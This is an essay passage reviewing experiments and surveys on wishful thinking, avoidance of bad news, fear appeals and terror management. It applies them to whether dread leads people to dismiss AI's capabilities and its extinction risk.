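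In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu tested whether people think an outcome is more likely when they want it to happen. In four experiments, they showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked how likely a random draw was to produce one of the colours. People gave no higher probability when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In another experiment, people estimated the chance of a large weekly change in the Dow Jones share index. Those who would win a prize if it happened thought it no more likely than those who would win if it didn't. Bar-Hillel and Budescu found only slight evidence of wishful thinking, in an experiment where people judged contests with money at stake on one of the contestants.

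In 2007, Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl combined the results of many such studies. When people had to make a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the next card from a pack would be marked, they more often predicted the outcome they wanted. But when they gave a probability or a confidence rating, their wishes made no reliable difference. People may treat a prediction as a guess and see no harm in guessing in their own favour. Owen's "never" is a prediction of this kind, so he might give a more moderate answer if someone asked him for a percentage.

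### Electric shocks and lost money

Most of the laboratory studies had offered people rewards, but Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, threatened them with unpleasant outcomes. In the first of five experiments, 60 people in Amsterdam looked at striped patches that leaned left or right. Before each patch, they saw a reminder of which direction could bring an electric shock. The patch appeared for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say which way it leaned. If it leaned the dangerous way, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. Each person had set the strength of the shock beforehand, at a level they rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain.

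Participants' answers had no effect on the shocks, and they could win up to €20 for judging accurately, so they had good reason to report what they saw. They were right about 72.3% of the harmless patches but 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The dangerous direction changed during the experiment, so a habit of seeing patches as leaning left couldn't explain the gap.

The other experiments took place online and used money.

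| Threat | Participants | What they judged | How much more accurate they were when the pattern was harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 60 | Which way a patch leaned | 4 percentage points |
| Losing £0.10 or £5 | 221 | Which way a patch leaned | 17 points |
| Losing £1 | 426 | Which way eight patches mostly leaned | 4 points |
| Losing £1 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | 8.5 points |
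| Losing £0.50 | 300 | Which way a patch leaned | 14 points |
| Missing a gain of £0.50 | 300 | Which way a patch leaned | −5 points |

The last two rows come from a single experiment in which all participants had the same expected earnings. Half began with £16 and could lose it in steps, and the other half began with nothing and could gain it in steps. Only the people facing losses saw what they wanted to see. The others were slightly pessimistic, perhaps as a hedge, because correctly guessing that they had missed a gain could still win them the accuracy bonus.

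Engelmann and colleagues think this explains why earlier researchers found so little, since most had studied gains. It can't be the whole explanation, because Bar-Hillel and Budescu studied losses too.

The experiments also show what makes the effect larger. Engelmann and colleagues began with a model in which a person shades her belief to reduce her dread, but pays for it in wrong answers and in the effort of fooling herself. The amount of wishful thinking, W, is then:

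W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ (sigma) is how strongly dread affects her, q is the chance that the dangerous pattern brings a shock, and Z is how bad the shock would be. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ (lambda) is how hard it is for her to fool herself, which increases when the evidence is clear. If the model is right, people should fool themselves more when the threat is worse, and less when the evidence is clear or the prize is large.

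Only the prediction about clear evidence held up in every experiment that tested it. In all four, wishful thinking grew as the patterns became harder to read. In the shock experiment, it reached about 8 points for the hardest patches and was statistically detectable only for those. The 36 people who said they always counted the dots were right 88% of the time and showed almost no wishful thinking.

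Making the threat worse had little effect on wishful thinking. When the possible loss rose from 10p to £5, average anxiety went from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. Paying people up to 200 times more for a right answer didn't reduce wishful thinking, except among some of those who counted dots and so got better evidence. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that this kind of self-deception is close to automatic and that only the clarity of the evidence limits it.

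In these experiments, a loss fifty times as large made people more anxious but did not clearly make them less realistic. The most anxious people engaged in somewhat more wishful thinking than calm ones, but the link was weak. These results count against the argument that people must be in denial about AI because extinction is the worst thing that could happen.

The effect on belief was also small. People in the shock experiment stated how sure they were of each answer, and on average they put the chance that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true figure was 50%. Dread changed some answers when people were unsure which pattern they had seen, but it didn't make anyone stop believing in the shocks.

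### A disease with a perfect test

People in those experiments had only seconds to talk themselves into a different belief, whereas someone whose parent has Huntington's disease may have decades. The disease gradually destroys control of movement and thought, usually from early middle age, and has no cure. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 people at risk have been able to find out for certain from a blood test whether they did.

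In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey followed 1,001 people at risk of Huntington's disease who hadn't taken the genetic test when the research began in 1999. The laboratory fee was about $200 to $300, but over ten years only about 7% of those who were still uncertain took the test. At regular visits, participants said how likely they thought they were to carry the gene, and a clinician examined them for early signs of the disease without telling them the result.

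People with few signs estimated their own risk at about 40% on average, not far below their actual risk. But their estimates barely rose as signs appeared. Among untested people whose signs left the clinician at least 99% sure, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of having the gene.

People who were uncertain whether they had the gene also planned as if they were healthy. They retired during the study at the same rate as people who knew they didn't have it, even when their symptoms made the disease at least 90% likely. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't.

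This is the best evidence that people can disbelieve something dreadful about their own lives, but there are other possible reasons for their optimism. Huntington's affects thinking, so some may have been confused. Oster and colleagues point out, however, that people with mild signs also failed to revise their estimates, and that confusion wouldn't always push estimates in the same direction. Some may not have noticed their symptoms. Oster and colleagues adjusted for that, but they couldn't know what each person had noticed. People who accepted what their symptoms meant were also more likely to take the test, so those who remained untested were probably more optimistic than average.

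Flat denial was uncommon even among these people, who faced a terrible disease and had every opportunity to deceive themselves. About nine in ten of those with unmistakable signs acknowledged that they might have it. Owen says "never" about a much less certain danger, which suggests that something besides dread may be involved.

Other evidence that people play down their own risks is more disputed. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that people who learn how common various misfortunes are revise their estimates of their own risk more when the news is good than when it is bad. Critics have since shown that correct reasoning could produce the same pattern. Engelmann and colleagues also mention a study of people deciding whether to visit a coffee shop during the Covid-19 pandemic. These people deceived themselves about the risk of infection to others but not to themselves, so they seem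 to have been relieving guilt more than fear.

### Declining to look is not the same as disbelieving

In the Huntington's study, people with symptoms declined the test and underestimated their risk. People without symptoms also declined it, but they had a fairly accurate idea of their chances. Someone can accept that her risk is about fifty-fifty and still not want to know the result, so declining the test isn't by itself evidence of denial.

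Investors show the same difference. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, studied how often people checked their investments online. In Swedish pension data from 2002 to 2004, a share index 1 percentage point higher relative to its average over the previous four days went with 120 to 140 more look-ups a day, a rise of just over 1%. Among customers of Vanguard, an American investment company, the same difference went with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, or 5% to 6%. People checked more when they expected good news and less when they expected bad. (Real ostriches don't bury their heads.)

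Karlsson and colleagues explain this with a model in which bad news hurts more once a person knows it for certain. In its simplest form, the benefit of looking now instead of later is:

benefit of looking now = (α − θ) × p

p is the gain or loss a person already expects, α (alpha) is the extra force that the news has when she sees it for certain, and θ (theta) is how slowly she gets used to it while she isn't looking. Suppose α is 0.5 and θ is 0.1. If she expects to have gained £100, looking now is worth the equivalent of £40 in extra pleasure, and if she expects to have lost £100, it costs her £40 in extra pain.

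An investor avoids checking her shares because she believes the market has fallen. If she had persuaded herself that they were fine, she would have no reason to avoid checking.

The logins could have other explanations. Newspapers might write more about rising markets, for instance, though Karlsson and colleagues knew of no evidence that they do. The Swedish result was also statistically weak in one of the two analyses. But Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2016) later reported a similar pattern in *Financial Attention*. Logins fell by 9.5% after market declines, and the effect appeared whether the researchers measured returns over a day, a week or a month. The pattern isn't universal, since some British investors have also checked more often after a bad day.

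People may even avoid bad news that they already know. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Utility* that customers of Barclays Stockbroking in Britain logged in more after a share they had just bought went up than after it went down. If the share had gained on a Friday, customers who logged in on Saturday were more likely to log in again on Sunday. The market was closed and the price couldn't have changed, so they were revisiting good news they already knew.

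In a follow-up experiment, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues emailed investors telling them how their largest shareholding had performed over six months, then offered to pay them to answer questions about it. Investors whose shares had gained were 20.8% more likely to accept than those whose shares had lost. In a second experiment, doubling the payment had less effect on acceptance than whether the shares had gained or lost. Many investors turned down easily earned money to avoid thinking about results they had already been shown.

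Avoiding the subject also affected people's other decisions. Barclays customers with a loss on one share traded all their other shares less, because trading meant logging in and seeing the loss.

Someone who never reads about AI may be like these investors, avoiding the subject because he half-expects bad news. If a pollster asked him, he might well say that AI was dangerous. Owen, by contrast, brings the subject up to dismiss it. Not looking can leave an outdated opinion uncorrected, but the login records don't show whether this happened to the investors.

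### Frightening messages

Research on warnings is closer to Owen's situation, because a warning about AI is also a message that people can accept or reject. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued that alarming news about global warming can make people doubt that the warming is happening. On their account, the idea that innocent people will suffer terribly threatens the belief that the world is just and orderly, and some people protect that belief by rejecting the news.

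They tested this in two experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the first, in which 97 Berkeley students filled in a questionnaire about how just they thought the world was. The students later read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Those who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical after reading the frightening version.

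For the second study, Feinberg and Willer recruited 45 participants online. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest unscrambled sentences with the opposite meaning. After an alarming message, the first group was more sceptical about climate change than the other group.

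If these results are right, they support the avoidance account, including the part about helplessness, since offering a solution seemed to prevent the backlash. But with only 45 people in two groups, a handful of unusual participants could have produced the difference. Willer and Feinberg, with two other researchers, later called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small to give a reliable answer, and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 participants (*The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021).

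Both men also took part in a much larger project on climate messages in general, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). The team first repeated tests of three well-known strategies on 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. Short messages usually have small effects, so a large effect in a group of 45 deserves suspicion.

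Frightening messages don't reliably increase concern either. In one experiment, a threatening message made young adults see more risk in climate change and feel more willing to campaign about it. When Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated that experiment in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, the message had neither effect.

The evidence from outside climate research mostly counts against a backlash. In a 2015 review, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, from studies of "fear appeals", messages that try to persuade by describing a danger. On average, these messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 of a standard deviation, enough that about 61% of the people who got them would score above the average of those who didn't. The messages worked better when they told people what they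 could do about the danger, but the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired.

Most of those messages concerned health, and a person who is afraid of lung cancer can stop smoking, while Owen can't do anything comparable about AI. The review also measured people's intentions and behavior more than their belief in the danger, and someone can cut down on cigarettes while doubting the statistics. Still, if fear commonly led to disbelief, some of these messages should have made people less willing to act, and on average they made people more willing.

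Gloom may affect what people do more than what they believe. An international team led by Madalina Vlasceanu and Kim Doell tested 11 common climate messages. Researchers from the team say in Resilience that the results fit the picture of a person who reads that we are all doomed, posts about it on social media and does nothing else. Such a person has accepted the bad news and is using it as an excuse, which is closer to implicatory denial than to disbelief.

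### Reminders of death

Terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues used to explain why people might dismiss talk of extinction, goes back to the anthropologist Ernest Becker. In *The Denial of Death* (1973), Becker argued that much of human culture is a defence against knowing that we will die. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned this into a testable theory.

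In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death and others write about a duller topic, such as watching television. Everyone then reads one essay that praises the United States and one that criticises it. In a 1994 study by Greenberg and colleagues, Americans who had written about death showed a stronger preference for the author who praised their country. The explanation was that belonging to a group that will outlive us makes death easier to bear, so a reminder of death makes us defend that group. A 2010 review by Brian Burke and colleagues found 277 experiments on reminders of death, with a fairly large average effect.

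Many Labs 4, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2022, then repeated the 1994 experiment with 2,220 participants at 21 laboratories. The effect didn't appear in the laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers or in those that worked from the published description. Pyszczynski and two colleagues objected that the project had included laboratories with fewer participants than its plan required. When they left those laboratories out, they found the effect among the ones that had followed the advice. Another team analysed the data under many rules for whom to include and concluded that, on the whole, the data still counted against the effect.

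One failed replication doesn't refute a whole theory. But even if the 1994 result were solid, we couldn't learn much about Owen from it. The participants defended their country, but they didn't stop believing in death. People defend many different things, so a reminder of death might make a technology founder more convinced that AI will save the world and a campaigner against AI more convinced that AI will end it.

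Another part of the theory fits Owen better. According to it, people who are consciously thinking about death push the thought away or tell themselves that it doesn't apply to them yet, because they are young, they exercise, or their grandmother lived to 95. "It's just autocomplete" could be a reply of this kind. Many Labs 4 didn't test this part of the theory, so the failed replication doesn't count against it, but the many experiments on patriotism and similar loyalties don't support it either.

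### Fear can also make people expect the worst

Fear often makes a danger seem more likely. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues ran an experiment with 973 Americans. They led some to focus on what made them afraid about terrorism and others on what made them angry, then asked both groups how likely various risks were. The frightened people gave higher estimates than the angry ones.

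This fits the hostility account better than the avoidance account. If anger makes people more optimistic about risk, someone furious with AI companies might underrate the danger of their products without being afraid of them.

Some people also expect the worst on purpose to avoid disappointment, which Engelmann and colleagues call defensive pessimism. People who scored higher on it tended to show less wishful thinking, although the link was clear only after the researchers excluded participants who had found the instructions difficult. A minority of participants were consistently pessimistic, seeing the dangerous pattern more often than they should have.

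The shock experiments and the terrorism study are compatible. A person may feel a general dread that makes the world seem dangerous and still interpret a blurry patch on a screen the way she'd prefer. But the two findings together mean that we can't tell just from knowing someone is afraid which way her beliefs will change.

### How well AI fits the conditions

Dread seems most likely to reduce belief when the evidence is unclear, the outcome is close and personal, and the person can do nothing about it. Some of these conditions are better supported than others.

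| Condition | Evidence that it matters | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is unclear | Strong. Wishful thinking grew as patterns became harder to read | Yes for extinction, no for whether AI can already do hard tasks |
| The outcome is close and personal | Indirect. The shocks came within seconds and Huntington's was people's own disease, but neither study compared near threats with distant ones | Partly for losing one's job, mostly not for extinction |
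| The person can do nothing about it | Moderate. Warnings work better with a remedy, but they don't backfire without one | Largely, for someone outside the industry and government |

Dread could easily influence Owen's opinion of how likely AI is to kill everyone, because the evidence is ambiguous and nobody can show him the answer. It should have much less influence on the other half of his remark, about whether AI can write a working program, because he could watch it do so. He could refuse to watch, but then he would be avoiding the evidence rather than misreading it.

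Extinction from AI is a more distant threat than the shocks in the experiments, so people have less motive to relieve their dread by disbelieving in it. Participants sat waiting for a shock that might arrive within eight seconds, whereas extinction has no date and would happen to everyone. Many people go for months without thinking about AI and extinction, so they have little distress to relieve. A parent who lies awake over it has more, and a researcher who thinks about it every day at work may too.

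AI risk is most like Huntington's disease in how little a person can do about it. Oster and colleagues use a model, similar to Engelmann's, which implies that people deceive themselves more readily when a false belief does them little harm. A person with the Huntington's gene who pretends to be healthy may retire too late, whereas Owen loses almost nothing by being wrong about extinction, since he would do the same things either way. The model therefore implies that he would deceive himself more readily than that person. But rewards for accuracy mostly failed to reduce wishful thinking in Engelmann's experiments, so having little to lose may not increase it much either.

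Neither half of what Owen says meets all three conditions, because the danger of extinction is unclear and out of his hands but far off, and what AI can already do is fairly clear. A translator wondering whether she will still have work in three years comes closer. The threat is personal and near, she can't be sure what her clients will do, and she may feel that nothing she learns now would make a difference. If dread makes people disbelieve in AI, we should see it in people like her.

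## Whether dread of AI leads people to dismiss it: the studies so far

Turing suspected that people put their heads in the sand about thinking machines, but for decades no one tested this experimentally. Nathan Meikle of the University of Kansas and Bryan Bonner of the University of Utah tried to test it in two experiments on several hundred Americans. *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024) reports that people underestimate AI because they underestimate exponential growth, and that they also reject the unwelcome results of rapid progress, even when they predicted the rate of progress themselves. In the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024), Meikle says that we want humans to be superior to AI, so "there's a chance that we are sticking our head in the sand".

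In one question, they asked people to imagine that AIs had become as intelligent as humans in 20 years, and to say how positive they felt about that future. Asking whether people welcome the prospect is better than assuming it. But someone who feels negative about it may be frightened or may just dislike AI, and the hostility account also predicts that dislike leads to disbelief.

The university's account gives no effect sizes, but Meikle had tested the same idea earlier and published the figures in full. His doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), describes six studies of Americans recruited online, three of them about unwelcome conclusions.

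### Forecasts built from people's own answers

In one of these experiments, 802 people first compared the current intelligence of humans and computers, choosing from options that ran from humans being a million times more intelligent to computers being a million times more intelligent. They then chose whether computers become 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250% more intelligent each year. Finally, they saw what their two answers implied for 50 years ahead and rated how far they agreed with it, from 1 to 7. For example, someone who answered that humans were a thousand times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year saw a projection that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

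Half the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. Meikle reasoned that people want to be competent and powerful, so they would mind computers overtaking humans more than computers overtaking chimpanzees. He did not ask participants whether they did.

Average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees, a very small gap of about 0.16 standard deviations. Among the 318 people who had chosen a growth rate of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89, a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. The middle of the scale is 4, so people in both groups leaned slightly towards agreeing. They accepted the forecast about humans a little less readily, but the difference is much smaller than Owen's "never" implies.

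The participants may also not have been inconsistent. They had said how fast computers improve each year, not that the pace would last for half a century. Someone can think a share is rising by 50% a year without believing that $1 of it will be worth about $640 million in 50 years. The absurd total would probably make them doubt that the rate can continue. Participants also had to choose from a short list of rates. Someone who believed in 10% growth had to pick 1% or 25%, and over 50 years, 10% growth multiplies the starting value by 117, while 25% growth multiplies it by about 70,000.

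These doubts apply to both groups, so they don't by themselves explain why participants agreed less with the forecast about humans. Poor arithmetic might explain it. A participant who can't follow the multiplication might ignore it and judge the bare claim, that computers will be far more intelligent than chimpanzees or humans, by how plausible it sounds. The claim about chimpanzees sounds more plausible to almost anyone, including a person who would be delighted by superhuman computers. The two groups also may not have judged equally large claims. People asked about chimpanzees could more easily start from the view that computers are already ahead, and the comparison of average agreement didn't adjust for these starting views. Meikle himself mentions that some participants may have rejected the idea that computers and living creatures have the same kind of intelligence.

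### Good futures and bad ones

In another of Meikle's experiments, which involved no arithmetic, 639 people read four predictions about technology. One group read only the predictions, a second read each with a welcome consequence added, and a third read each with an unwelcome one.

| Prediction | Welcome consequence | Unwelcome consequence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2060, computers and robots can do most tasks that people can do today | People are free to pursue their passions | Mass unemployment |
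| By 2040, all cars on the road drive themselves | People can sleep, eat or watch films in the car | People may no longer drive |
| By 2080, computers are far more capable than humans in every way | Computers can solve problems such as world hunger | Computers can govern humans |
| By 2080, robots have meaningful relationships with humans | They keep lonely people company | They replace some human friends |

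Before rating each statement, participants wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if it were true. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain predictions, 4.15 for the welcome versions and 3.66 for the unwelcome ones. The half-point drop is about 0.39 standard deviations, and participants' general optimism didn't account for it.

This is better evidence that an unpleasant prospect is harder to accept. Although a longer statement contains more that could be false, the welcome versions were also longer, and people accepted them no less readily than the shorter ones. Engelmann and colleagues found a similar pattern with money, where the threat of a loss affected people's judgement and the hope of a gain did not.

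Participants rated each statement as a whole. Someone could fully expect computers to do most human work by 2060 and still disagree that this would cause mass unemployment, because earlier machines didn't. Her rating would fall even though her view of AI's abilities had not changed. Some people may also have used "disagree" to express disapproval, since it is awkward to click "agree" on a statement about computers governing humans, even if you only mean that it will happen. The experiment would have come closer to Owen's case if participants had read about the unemployment and then rated only the prediction about computers.

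A third experiment, with 909 people, raises a different difficulty for the avoidance account. Participants read that computers would either help humans in their jobs or replace them, then spent three minutes writing about the good or bad sides of such a world. They then rated their agreement with a statement that this would happen to essentially all jobs and bring either prosperity or poverty. Agreement averaged 4.09 for prosperity and 3.48 for poverty.

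Meikle also varied the speed of change, so the statement gave the date as 2055, 2101 or 4516. Unemployment in 4516 won't affect anyone now alive, so if dread lowered people's agreement with the bad forecast, the gap between the good and bad versions should have been much wider for 2055. The gap didn't differ reliably between the dates. With about 150 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, as Meikle points out. Still, it could have revealed an effect of dread, and instead it found a general reluctance to agree with gloomy statements, whatever the date.

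When Meikle simply asked people when powerful AI would arrive, they gave earlier dates than experts had. In a separate study of 388 people, some estimated when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median participant saw an even chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2055. AI experts who had answered the same question a few years earlier gave 2045 and 2075. Participants also expected a machine to pass for human in an hour's typed conversation sooner than experts did. Meikle had predicted that participants would give later dates than experts on both questions. If wanting to stay superior made people push the prospect away, it should have affected these answers too.

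In his first study, which asked 213 people in September 2017 when computers would manage 12 tasks, some did answer "never". Between 5% and 15% said this about each of four things that computers had already done, such as beating professional poker players and identifying types of cancer, and 73% said it about founding a religion. The study offers no evidence that those who said "never" were more frightened than the rest. A person who says that computers will never beat a poker professional, months after one had, sounds much like Owen, but may not have heard the news, since most people don't follow computer poker.

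### Changing what counts as human

Owen's "just autocomplete" plays down an achievement more than it makes a forecast. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford, noticed something similar when the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes Santoro as saying that people "often seemed defensive" and steered the conversation to what AI couldn't yet do. Others said the program had no real intelligence and was only mimicking and matching patterns.

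The two psychologists listed 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI can do to some extent, such as using language and logic and recognising faces. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. In a survey of 200 people, most agreed with this division. About 800 others then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 human attributes was to being human.

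Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. So did participants in another version, who were only told that AI was improving. In a summary for SPSP, a professional society for social psychologists, Santoro and Monin report nearly 5,000 participants across four experiments. All four took place before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar.

Their explanation is that people define their own group by contrast with others. When AI becomes good at logic, logic no longer sets humans apart, so people attach more importance to something that does. They would be reacting to a threat to the sense of human superiority that Turing had in mind. Another explanation is that reading about AI reminds people of what machines lack, without making them feel threatened.

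On either explanation, the participants hadn't disbelieved the news about AI. They rated what matters about being human, not what AI can do. Someone who thought the news was false would have had no reason to look for a new way that humans are special. A person who says "fine, it can reason, but it can't love" has accepted the claim about reasoning.

One result counts against reading Owen's remark as a defence of this kind. Santoro and Monin had also expected people to play down the abilities that AI shares with us, but readers of the AI article thought logic and language were as essential to being human as other people did. Calling AI "just" autocomplete does play down such an ability, because it treats a skill as trivial once a machine has it. People may well say such things when they feel threatened, but reading about AI did not produce that reaction in the experiments.

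### The same poem under two labels

There is much more evidence that people mark down work by AI. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 preregistered experiments in which 27,491 participants rated the quality of creative writing. In one, everybody read a poem by ChatGPT, but some were told that ChatGPT had written it and others that a poet had. Across the experiments, people gave lower ratings when they thought AI had written a piece or helped a human write it.

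The words were the same, so the quality of the writing can't explain the difference. A reader can therefore underrate an AI's work even with the work in front of him. This means an hour with a good system might not change Owen's mind. He might read a fine poem and find it hollow because he knew an AI wrote it.

But the label seems to have worked by making the writing feel less authentic, which isn't the same as making it frightening. Many people value a poem about grief partly because somebody grieved, and they may enjoy it less if they learn that nobody did. That is a judgement about what poems are for, and a person can hold it while knowing exactly what the machine can do. A lower rating is harder to defend when readers are rating the quality of the writing. Even there, dislike explains the penalty as well as dread does, much as it could explain why Hemesath and Tepe's participants misread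 statistics about parking permits. To show that dread was responsible, researchers would have to find that the most frightened readers lowered their ratings the most.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Poems and parking permits have little to do with extinction, the danger that Owen calls marketing. The largest experiments on that danger, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, as critics often say it does. They were not designed to test whether dread leads people to dismiss the danger.

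In 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain took part in three experiments. One group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the style constant.

People who saw the catastrophe headlines rated catastrophe as more likely than the control group did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if frightening news made most people disbelieve the risk. In the first experiment, the headlines raised ratings of whether AI would cause such disasters, or be capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, these ratings rose by 0.25 points. Ratings on a ten-point scale in the same experiment rose by 0.31 points, but this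 increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they had tested.

The headlines didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms either, so the experiments give little support to the objection that talk of extinction distracts from them. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

This is the best direct evidence about frightening news and belief in AI's dangers, and it goes against the simplest form of the avoidance account. It agrees with the research on health warnings, in which fear moved people in the intended direction on average. The headlines also moved people in that direction without offering a remedy.

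An average can hide people who moved the other way, though. If one participant in five reacted like Owen and lowered their rating by half a point, while the rest raised theirs by 0.44, the average would still rise by about 0.25. The result is therefore compatible with an avoidance account that applies only to a minority. Such an account could be enough to explain flat dismissal of the risk, which polls suggest is a minority view. But its supporters would have to say in advance which people it applies to.

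The conditions also differed from ordinary life. Hoes and Gilardi recruited people for a survey and showed them the headlines, whereas Owen can scroll past. Participants gave their ratings in the same session, before they had time to talk themselves out of what they had read. Five short news items may not have frightened many of them. The second experiment recorded people's feelings towards AI, but the published analysis is about distraction and doesn't compare frightened participants with calm ones.

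### Workers who expect AI to take their jobs

Dread should be more likely to affect what people believe about their own jobs. Meikle cites a 2018 Gallup survey that seems at first to show this clearly. About three-quarters of Americans were optimistic about what AI would do for their lives, and nearly as many expected it to destroy more jobs than it created, but most didn't think it would eliminate their own.

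Some of these people may have been reassuring themselves, but most of them could have been right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine workers in ten would be correct to say theirs was safe. The survey would show wishful thinking only if far more people felt safe than could actually be safe, or if people in the most exposed jobs felt as safe as everyone else.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a newer survey, shows how people respond to the belief once they hold it. It covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The pollster More in Common collected the data, and Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the project. Workers said how large a guaranteed income, as a share of their current salary, would persuade them to give up their job. One in five said they would stay even if offered 120%.

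People who thought AI more likely to automate their job would accept less money to leave it. Each increase of one standard deviation in perceived threat went with a fall of 2 to 4 percentage points in the share of their salary they wanted. So if a worker earning $50,000 would want $40,000 (80%) to leave, a similar worker whose perceived threat was one standard deviation higher would accept $38,000 to $39,000.

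Workers who take the threat seriously would be expected to answer this way, since a job that may soon disappear is worth less. They differ from the people at risk of Huntington's disease who went on planning as though they were healthy. But the workers were answering a hypothetical question, and Jacobs warns that the cause could be different. Gloomy people might both expect their jobs to be automated and be willing to leave for less.

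In the survey, a third of respondents valued their job mainly for the purpose or learning it gave them, and about a quarter mainly for the pay. The link between feeling threatened and accepting less was stronger in the first group, even though they would seem to have the most reason to avoid thinking about the threat, because no benefit payment could replace what they would lose. Their views of politics also worsened more when they expected AI to harm jobs in their industry.

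So attachment to a job doesn't seem to stop people from reacting to the threat once they see it, but it may stop some from seeing it. A translator who has convinced herself that AI will never do her work would report a low threat, and so might a roofer who has good reason to feel safe. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by looking only at the link between how threatened people feel and how much they would lose by leaving their jobs. They would also need to measure how exposed each person's job is, then check whether those with the most exposed jobs who care most about them report less danger than the facts warrant.

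### Looking away from AI

People could also handle dread by never reading about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues note that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the prominent warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until stories about AI and suicide spread in late August 2025.

However, people can show little interest in a topic without avoiding it. People in their survey ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, and few people look up something they think matters less than all of those. Unlike the investors' logins, a total count of searches can't show whether people look less when they expect bad news. The burst of interest in the suicides also shows that a distressing story about AI can attract attention.

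Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people in the AI safety community are unusual because they can think about extinction and still act, and that much of the public may not be able to do this. This is possible, but their message test can't show it because it didn't measure distress.

None of these studies measured people's dread of AI, gave them good evidence about it, and found that the most frightened were the slowest to believe that evidence. Nor did any of the experiments vary what people could do about the danger. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI, but they treated signing as a result of the headlines, not as something that might make them easier to accept. The claim that helplessness turns dread of AI into disbelief therefore rests on studies of other dangers.

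## How to test the denial explanation against its rivals

Frightening people and seeing whether they disbelieve what they hear isn't enough to find out whether dread makes them dismiss AI, because people can react differently to the same news if they trust its source differently. Suppose Owen and Priya both think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system can do most of a junior programmer's job. The company that built it then publishes a report in which the system does exactly that. Priya's estimate rises to 25%, while Owen's hardly moves.

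A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. An unbiased person multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Priya thinks the report would be three times more likely, which gives her odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. Owen thinks the company would publish something flattering almost regardless of whether the claim were true, so he puts the figure at 1.2. His odds become 1.2 to 9, or about 12%. Neither has made a mistake or let a wish affect the result.

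Tom starts at 10% too, and trusts the company as much as Priya does. He dreads losing his job, so he multiplies the report's proper weight of 3 by 0.4, which also gives 1.2. He ends at 12%, like Owen. Nobody could tell from their answers that Owen is suspicious of companies and Tom is afraid.

Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, argues that this problem is general. In his model, anyone whose wishes affect their beliefs has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary unbiased person who would believe the same things after seeing any piece of evidence. (Bayesian reasoning is the kind of updating that Priya and Owen did.) So the way Owen reacts to news can't prove that he has a motive. Showing that an unbiased person could have reacted in the same way doesn't clear him either, because an unbiased person could also have reacted as Tom did.

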